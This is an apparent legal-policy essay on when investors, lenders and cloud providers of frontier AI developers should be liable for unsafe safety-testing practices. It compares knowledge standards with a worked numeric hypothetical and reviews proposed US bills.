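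The OECD guidance is voluntary, and companies have to set their own priorities because its practical examples are not a complete checklist. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the approach but criticizes the final text for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. An investor could follow all six steps in the guidance and still not know which tests to ask about.

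Guides for investors focus more on choosing companies. In 2023 Radical Ventures, a venture fund that invests only in AI, released a free framework to help other funds assess the risks of young AI companies, based on the material it uses in its own deals. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024) encourages larger institutions to discuss responsible AI with company boards and with the fund managers they hire. Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of founders and investors, asks for governance, openness, forecasts of risks and benefits, safety tests and continuing improvement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development*. Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build a Responsible AI* reports that thirty-five venture firms promised to consider the coalition's protocol in due diligence.

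UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, recommends that investors use a 15-minute first call to ask for a live demonstration, the profit margin on AI revenue, and the names of the three biggest customers and how they use the product each day. These are sensible questions for finding out whether a business is real, but the invented developer could answer all three well.

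The best evidence on whether investors look at safety is a survey of 56 venture capital professionals by Reframe Venture, a group promoting responsible investment, conducted between September 2025 and February 2026. Nearly three quarters thought companies with better AI practices would make more money. Yet only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good, and 27% felt they had enough expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence, according to the trade body UK Private Capital (2026).

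The sample is small, and the true share may be lower because people who answer a survey on responsible AI probably care about it more than most. The survey also measured what investors said they do, not whether any of them changed or refused a deal. Reframe Venture reports growing interest in its due-diligence tool, but that is weak evidence that investors are using it.

These figures could help either side in court. A claimant can use the guides to argue that a reasonable investor would have asked about safety. The investor can answer that most of its competitors don't ask. That answer might not be enough, because American courts do not always accept common practice as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios then.

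### What cloud providers can check

A cloud provider may know much less about a customer than an investor does, especially if the customer signed up on standard terms. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting the know-your-customer rule from banking. Cloud providers would verify the identities of their largest AI customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. Officials and companies would set a threshold of computing power that covers the most advanced models but excludes ordinary customers, and would update it over time.

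California nearly adopted a version of this idea in SB 1047. Before a customer used enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a very large computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's computers promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, does not impose these duties on cloud providers.

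In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist malicious hacking. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks rest on an earlier order, so the department could still revive them. For now, the main pressure on providers to examine AI customers comes from the export-control guidance of May 2025.

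Without reading a customer's data, a cloud provider knows who pays, which chips the customer rents, how many and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and the volume of traffic between machines, which helps distinguish one large training job from thousands of small tasks.

A cloud provider can estimate whether a customer has reached SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations from the number of chips rented, their speed and the rental time. Suppose the customer rents 100,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The estimate could be too high if the chips sit idle or serve existing users, or too low if the customer has split the training between several providers, because each would see only its own share.

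None of this shows whether the customer tested its model properly. Identity checks would be most useful for spotting unknown developers, since the operators of the largest companies are already known. But when a customer crosses the threshold, the provider could ask whether it is training an advanced model, where it has published its framework and which evaluator will test the result. After that, the provider could no longer claim ignorance of what its computers were for. It would still lack actual knowledge of skipped tests unless someone told it or its own engineers saw the tests stop.

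### Pass marks, competition and secrecy

There is no agreement on what a developer must do to pass a safety investigation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. METR and Anthropic could examine the same models and disagree about whether they had crossed a warning threshold. An investor without its own specialists is unlikely to judge this more reliably.

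An investigator can check whether a developer kept its promises, including any promise to delay a model whose test results exceed a limit. But a developer that promises little can pass this check more easily. A partner should therefore compare the developer's safety framework with those of similar developers, and ask about any test that most of them run and this developer doesn't.

Competition for deals is a more practical obstacle. A popular developer can choose among investors, so an investor that demands test logs may lose its place to one that asks only about revenue. Funds that buy small stakes have especially little power. They could share the cost and risk by letting the lead investor commission one investigation for the whole round, as long as each fund receives the findings and not just an assurance of safety. The institutions that invest in venture funds may also apply pressure.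 About half of the investors in Reframe Venture's survey expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund. That might lead to a few more questions, but a fund that fears losing a good deal will probably still sign.

Secrecy is the hardest of the three to deal with. A developer has good reason to keep its methods from a cloud provider that competes with it, and test results can also reveal how to misuse a model. An independent evaluator partly solves this because it can read everything and tell the partner only what matters for safety. But thieves target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

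If the agreement lets the evaluator report only that it "completed its review," the partner learns almost nothing and can later claim ignorance. The agreement should at least require the evaluator to tell the partner about any unresolved serious danger, any test the developer skipped, and any evidence the evaluator was not allowed to see. The partner can understand these facts without knowing the model's design, and could not easily deny knowing them later.

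## Which standard leads partners to look, and which leads them to look away

A partner's incentive to order a safety investigation depends partly on the rule a court would apply if the model injured someone. Under some rules American courts use, a partner is better off not investigating.

### A hypothetical with numbers

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's testing practice is unsafe. An unsafe practice would cause $50 million of harm on average. The investor can pay $1 million to find out for certain. Correcting an unsafe practice would cost another $10 million and remove the harm.

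These figures are invented. The example assumes that the investor pays for the inquiry, the correction and, if a court holds it liable, the whole loss. It also assumes that courts make no mistakes and that the developer won't fix the problem on its own.

Asking costs the investor $4 million on average, which is $1 million for the inquiry plus a 30% chance of spending $10 million on the correction. It prevents $15 million of harm on average (30% of $50 million), so society gains $11 million. Asking is also better than correcting the practice without checking, which would cost $10 million every time even though usually nothing is wrong.

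The investor may consider only its own costs and not society's gain. Its choice then depends on what staying ignorant would cost it under each rule.

| Rule | Average cost of not asking | Average cost of asking | Cheapest choice | Average harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | $0 | $1 million | Don't ask | $15 million |
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $4 million | Don't ask | $15 million |
| Willful blindness | $0 | $4 million | Don't ask | $15 million |
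| Recklessness, if the investor has considered the risk | $15 million | $4 million | Ask and correct | $0 |
| Constructive knowledge, including what a reasonable inquiry would have found | $15 million | $4 million | Ask and correct | $0 |
| The same, with a defense for asking | $15 million | $1 million | Ask but correct nothing | $15 million |
| The same, with a defense for asking and correcting | $15 million | $4 million | Ask and correct | $0 |

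Under an actual-knowledge rule, an investor that never asks pays nothing. If it asks and finds the fault, it must either spend $10 million or risk paying $50 million. Not asking therefore saves it $4 million on average, and users bear the $15 million.

Willful blindness probably doesn't change this result, because it requires a "high probability" and a 30% suspicion falls short of that. The doctrine matters more when the suspicion is stronger. If the chance of an unsafe practice were 60%, an investor that deliberately avoided the truth would face $30 million of liability on average, compared with $7 million if it asked. An investor that simply never asked might still escape liability.

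A recklessness rule works well against an investor that has estimated the risk at 30%. The investor knows the danger is substantial, and it can hardly justify ignoring it if removing it would have cost much less than the expected harm. But an investor that never considers the risk isn't reckless, so the rule could discourage investors from employing anyone to estimate such risks.

Constructive knowledge removes that advantage only if courts interpret it broadly. If a court considers only the information the investor already had, the investor can protect itself by collecting very little. If the court also considers what a careful investor would have gone on to discover, asking becomes the cheaper choice. Judges already make a similar calculation in negligence cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an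 accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under that test, a reasonable investor would ask, given the figures here.

A badly designed due-diligence defense can undo this. If an investor can qualify for the defense just by asking questions, it pays $1 million for a consultant's checklist, files the result and corrects nothing. Society then loses $16 million on average, which is worse than having no liability. The defense has to require the investor to act on what it finds, as Congress did in 2002 for buyers of contaminated land.

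### Partners that bear only part of the loss

Few partners would pay for the whole loss. Asking costs $4 million and prevents $15 million of harm, so it is worthwhile only for a partner that bears more than about 27% of the loss, or $13.3 million of the $50 million. A partner that bears between 20% and 27% would correct a fault it already knew about but wouldn't pay to look for one. A partner that bears less than 20% would leave even a known fault alone, because correcting it would cost $10 million, more than the partner's share of the loss.

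A partner may fall below these levels for several reasons. A court may divide the damages among many defendants. Injured users may be unable to prove their case, and a partner that expects to lose only one suit in four will treat a $50 million loss as a $12.5 million one. The partner may also have invested through a company with few assets of its own.

Suppose four funds would each pay a quarter of the damages. Investigating and correcting any problem alone would cost a fund $4 million but save it only $3.75 million on average, so none investigates. If they shared the work, each would spend $1 million and save $3.75 million. A law that divides damages among partners should therefore let them rely on a shared investigation, provided each reads the findings. Making every fund liable for the whole loss would also give each a reason to investigate, but a fund with 1% of the shares could end up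 paying all the damages.

A developer can also promise to reimburse its partners for any damages they pay. This returns the loss to the company best able to prevent it, provided the developer has enough money. If the developer is insolvent, the promise is worth little, so the partner still has a reason to ask about safety.

### Developers that cannot pay

If developers could always pay for the harm they caused, there would be much less reason to make their partners liable. A developer that expected to pay $50 million for an unsafe practice would spend $10 million to correct it. But a developer with only $8 million in assets can't lose more than that, so correcting the practice would cost it more than a judgment would.

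*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes parties that are "judgment proof", meaning they can't fully pay what a court orders them to pay. Such a party has too little reason to take care, because part of the loss falls on other people whatever it does. A partner can restore the incentive, but only if it has enough assets and some way to make the developer safer. No partner could pay for the worst accidents people fear from AI. Even Google would be judgment proof against a catastrophe that caused trillions of dollars of damage.

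Making lenders liable can also lead to more accidents. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found this in a model of a lender, a possible victim and a firm that may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. The lender charges the firm more to cover its risk, which leaves the firm with less to lose.

In the AI example, suppose the lender can't tell whether the developer is safe, and every unsafe practice leads to an accident that ruins the developer. The lender expects to pay an average of $15 million in damages. It can recover this only in the 70% of cases where the developer survives, so it must charge about $21.4 million extra. A developer that had expected a $25 million profit now has only $3.6 million to lose in an accident, so it has less reason to avoid one.

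Pitchford concluded that lenders should bear only part of the loss, or that firms should have to hold a minimum amount of their owners' money. In a 2001 reply to critics, Pitchford accepted that the harmful effect is weaker when lenders have a lot of money and bargaining power. The largest AI investors have both, but a small lender may have neither.

The lender's access to information also matters. A lender that can inspect the tests and order a correction needs to recover only $4 million, so the developer keeps $21 million of its expected profit. *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, by Boyer and Laffont, likewise treats a bank's information about a borrower as central to the effects of making the bank liable. This difference in access is a good reason to be stricter with a lead investor that reads board papers than with one of a hundred lenders that see only accounts. Developers could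 try to exploit the more lenient treatment by replacing a single bank with thousands of bondholders, none of whom has enough at stake to investigate.

The law can also give lenders a reason to look that doesn't depend on what they knew. When a borrower fails, secured lenders normally get paid before injured people. Suppose the law reversed that order. If a developer owed its lender $40 million and had $40 million left after an unsafe model injured users, the users would take all of it and the lender would get nothing. If the lender's expected loss from this risk were $12 million, it would be worth spending $4 million beforehand to check the developer's practices and correct the unsafe one. But the change would also make borrowing more expensive for safe developers, unless they could prove to lenders that they were safe.

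Another option is to require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that such requirements can reduce risk but may exclude parties with few assets from worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can see how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer that charged every developer the same $15 million premium would give none of them a reason to test more. It would have to inspect their tests and charge safer developers less, which again requires deciding what a good test program looks like.

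### Who can stop an unsafe release?

The ability to pay isn't enough to justify making a partner liable, since a partner that can't influence the developer would only be an insurer. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examined when the law should make people liable for misconduct they didn't commit but might have prevented. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples. Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability made sense when penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene, and the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and reliably prevent it.

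A developer that can't pay for the harm it might cause meets the condition about penalties. An investor that profits from an early launch probably has too little reason to delay it. The condition about prevention is harder to meet. If one cloud provider refuses to run an unsafe model and the developer moves it to another within a week, the refusal protects nobody. Liability would have to apply to all the main providers, much as section 11 applies to every underwriter. A provider with the only large cluster available could do more to prevent harm by refusing, and an investor whose money the developer needs to survive could itself demand the correction.

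Detection costs also vary. The hypothetical investor can investigate for $1 million because the developer gives it access. If an outsider had to spend $12 million to learn the same thing, its inquiry and any correction would cost, on average, as much as the harm they prevented.

In areas such as finance and environmental protection, the law already requires some large companies to police the businesses they deal with. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how these companies must reserve a right to inspect in their contracts, and must pressure or punish a business when they find a violation. Van Loo sees this as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that bad design would create "unaccountable authority." That danger is serious in AI because the largest cloud providers also compete with the developers they host. A provider could call a competitor's model unsafe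 and suspend it just before a launch. The developer would need a quick way to appeal the decision to someone independent.

### Thinner files and fewer partners

Unlike the inquiry in the hypothetical, a real one can miss the truth, because what it finds depends on which tests the developer runs and what the developer records. A liability rule can change both. If partners become liable because of what they read, the developer's lawyers may advise staff to discuss failures by phone rather than in writing, and to avoid tests that might produce bad results.

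Suppose the developer keeps such poor records that an inquiry finds only half of the unsafe practices. If the investor has a defense whenever it makes a reasonable inquiry and corrects what it finds, its average cost falls from $4 million to $2.5 million because it finds fewer problems to correct. Users are left with $7.5 million of harm. The investor would save money by choosing developers that document less.

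To prevent this, courts could treat missing tests or records as a red flag and refuse the defense to a partner that accepted them without a good explanation. Legislators could also require developers to keep the records, as California already does for the full versions of redacted safety documents. Protecting developers from lawsuits merely for running a test and finding a fault would also help, though the protection should end if they sell the model without correcting the fault.

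Some partners would leave instead of investigating. An investor that expects to make only $3 million from a deal won't spend $4 million on safety. Little is lost by its leaving if the model isn't worth making safe, but the investor receives only part of the model's value, so some useful projects could lose their funding. A partner might also investigate, discover a fault and withdraw without correcting it, and the developer could then find a less careful replacement. A duty to report serious dangers would help, because a regulator could act after the partner had gone.

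The largest companies would find these costs easiest to bear. A $1 million inquiry would add 20% to the cost of a $5 million investment but 0.01% to the cost of a $10 billion one. Large cloud providers already employ engineers who can read test logs, whereas a small fund would have to hire them. If small funds leave the market, developers will depend even more on a few big companies. Legislators could exempt small investments from any duty to inquire, but they would need a rule to stop investors from splitting a large investment into small ones to qualify.

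The size of these effects is uncertain. Pollution rose after American courts gave parent companies more protection, which suggests that controlling owners respond to liability, but nobody has run a comparable test on investors in AI developers.

### What scholars and legislators have proposed

Scholars writing about tort law and advanced AI have focused mostly on developers. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability for harm caused by advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages when an accident reveals that a developer risked a far larger disaster that nobody could pay for. The punitive damages address the judgment-proof problem by charging the developer for the risk of a catastrophe while it can still pay.

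Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey reviewed existing American law in a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. They found that developers already face substantial liability, though it is uncertain how courts will apply the law. If they are right, partners have a financial reason to care about safety, since a large judgment could make a developer's shares worthless. That reason is weaker for a cloud provider that has already been paid.

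California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery. Suppose a technology company trained its riskiest models in a subsidiary with almost no assets so that injured people could collect nothing. The bill could have made the parent pay, even if nobody there knew which tests the subsidiary had skipped.

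The clause is useful against deliberate underfunding, but its scope is narrow. Affiliates are normally companies under common control, so it would probably not have covered a minority investor or an independent cloud provider. It also depended on why the companies had chosen their structure, which can be as hard to prove as what they knew about safety.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system. A company that bought a model outright would therefore count as a developer, at least for its own later sales. Owning shares in a company that owns a model would not by itself make a shareholder a developer.

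The bill also covers deployers, who use or operate an AI system for themselves or for others. An injured person can hold a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer can't be made to answer for the harm, for example because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the deployer knew anything. A cloud provider that runs a developer's model for its own customers might well be a deployer, but one that only rents out computers probably wouldn't be.

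This rule would give deployers a strong reason to investigate developers, though not necessarily their safety practices. A deployer can have the claim against it dismissed if the developer is before the court and able to pay any likely judgment, as long as the deployer hasn't substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. A cautious cloud provider might therefore check the developer's finances and insurance but ignore its safety tests. The financial checks would still help injured people get paid, and an insurer might look at the tests.

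The *AI LEAD Act* allows suits against "a developer or deployer", and its liability provisions don't mention aiding and abetting. After *Cisco*, an investor that knowingly paid for an unsafe release would probably not be liable under the Act. Other bills also focus on developers. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, as summarized by Sen. Blackburn's office, would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* defines covered developers as those who design, produce or modify an advanced system for commerce, according to Congress Docket.

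The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, covers funders. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of six listed traits, such as the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, including for attempts to get around the bans.

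An investor could be reckless under this bill if it knew of a substantial risk that its money would pay for a forbidden system. A Reason article opposing the bill points out that the sponsors have said today's models can already automate research. After such a public statement, a funder of a leading developer would struggle to claim it was unaware of the risk. The word "fund" doesn't naturally describe renting out computers, but a cloud provider that stores a model on its servers might "possess" it.

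The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, until a new federal department had set rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

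Other bills would restrict money or computers regardless of what anyone knew about safety. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Sanders's office, describes a bill that would stop construction of new data centers until national safeguards were in place. *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, on congress.wiki, describes one that would prohibit American investment in certain Chinese AI companies. These bans would be easier to enforce than a rule about knowledge, because officials can see whether someone built a data center or bought shares. But they would apply equally to careful and careless partners, so they would give neither a reason to inspect a developer's tests.

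### The case for an intent rule

Under the rule in *Cox*, a partner would be liable only if it encouraged the unsafe conduct or supplied something tailored to it. This rule prevents none of the $15 million of harm in the hypothetical, but there are still good reasons to prefer it.

Under an intent rule, an investor can read a developer's test results without becoming liable merely because it learns of a fault. Suppose the results would help the investor price the developer's shares, and that this information is worth $2 million to it. Under an intent rule, it spends $1 million and reads the results. Under an actual-knowledge rule, the same inquiry also carries an average cost of $3 million for corrections, so the investor doesn't ask. An investor that has read bad results might offer less for the shares, which gives the developer some reason to fix the fault. It could also discuss the results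 openly with the developer, since emails about them would not make it liable.

Intent is also easier for a partner to assess in advance. A cloud provider knows whether it wants a customer to hide failed tests, but not whether a jury will decide, after someone has died, that two weeks of testing was obviously too little. Everyone who deals with an advanced AI developer knows that its models could cause harm, and some developers warn of catastrophe in their filings. If knowledge of danger were enough for liability, nearly every supplier to the industry could be sued, including electricity companies. The requirement of substantial assistance would defeat many of these claims, but often only after years of expensive litigation.

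Suppliers might also drop a developer on suspicion, without giving it a chance to defend itself. In a democracy, elected legislators arguably should decide how much testing is enough, and they can regulate the developer directly. They could require audits, insurance or minimum assets without asking what any investor knew. In Pitchford's model, a minimum equity requirement was as efficient as partial lender liability, which supports this argument.

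Direct regulation can't replace partner liability until it exists. The three state laws on frontier AI concern catastrophes, and injured people generally can't sue under them. Few partners want a model to hurt anyone, so an intent rule would almost never make a partner pay, even if the developer was bankrupt and the partner had read the results of every failed test. The argument about certainty is also weaker for deception, because a partner can recognize deception without a settled testing standard.

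An intent rule therefore suits a supplier that sells a standard service and can't see what its customers do. It is much less suitable for a partner that controls the developer, because that partner can easily check the developer's work and order it to fix problems.

### Matching the standard to the partner

The table applies this reasoning to different partners under a possible law, not current law. Each standard includes those above it on the scale of knowledge, so a partner that could be liable for acting recklessly could also be liable for acting knowingly or intentionally.

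A graduated rule would encourage partners to give up board seats and inspection rights to qualify for an easier standard. Legislators could limit this by classifying partners partly by the share of money or computing power they supply. They could also protect ordinary oversight, as the 1996 law on lenders does. Even the strictest standards would fail if the partner bore too little of the loss. A controlling owner that expected to pay only a quarter of the damages, for example, would still save money by staying ignorant.

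| Partner | Control over the developer | Access to information | Suitable standard | How it could avoid liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider or bank with a standard account | It can only end the service. | Usage or payment records | Intent | Don't encourage the wrong or tailor services to it. |
| Small shareholder, or one of many lenders | Little or none | Accounts and public statements | Actual knowledge, including willful blindness | Give no new help after learning of the wrong. |
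| Lead investor or main lender | It can refuse money and may veto budgets. | Due diligence and often board papers | Recklessness | Follow up red flags and withhold payment until the developer resolves them. |
| Cloud or technology partner that places staff with the developer or reviews its releases | It can delay or refuse a release. | Technical records and test results | Constructive knowledge of what its staff could reasonably have found | Investigate, report serious dangers, and refuse to support an unsafe release. |
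| License-and-hire partner | Little, unless it still supplies the developer | What the engineers it hired remember | Actual knowledge for any continuing help | Question the engineers and stop supporting a product they know is unsafe. |
| Would-be buyer before closing | None; it can set conditions for the purchase. | The data room, for a short time | Actual knowledge, including willful blindness, if it also provides help | Read the files and make repairs a condition of closing. |
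| Controlling owner, including a buyer after closing | It can order tests, repairs or withdrawal. | Everything the developer has | Constructive knowledge, with a duty to inquire | Investigate promptly and correct what it finds. |
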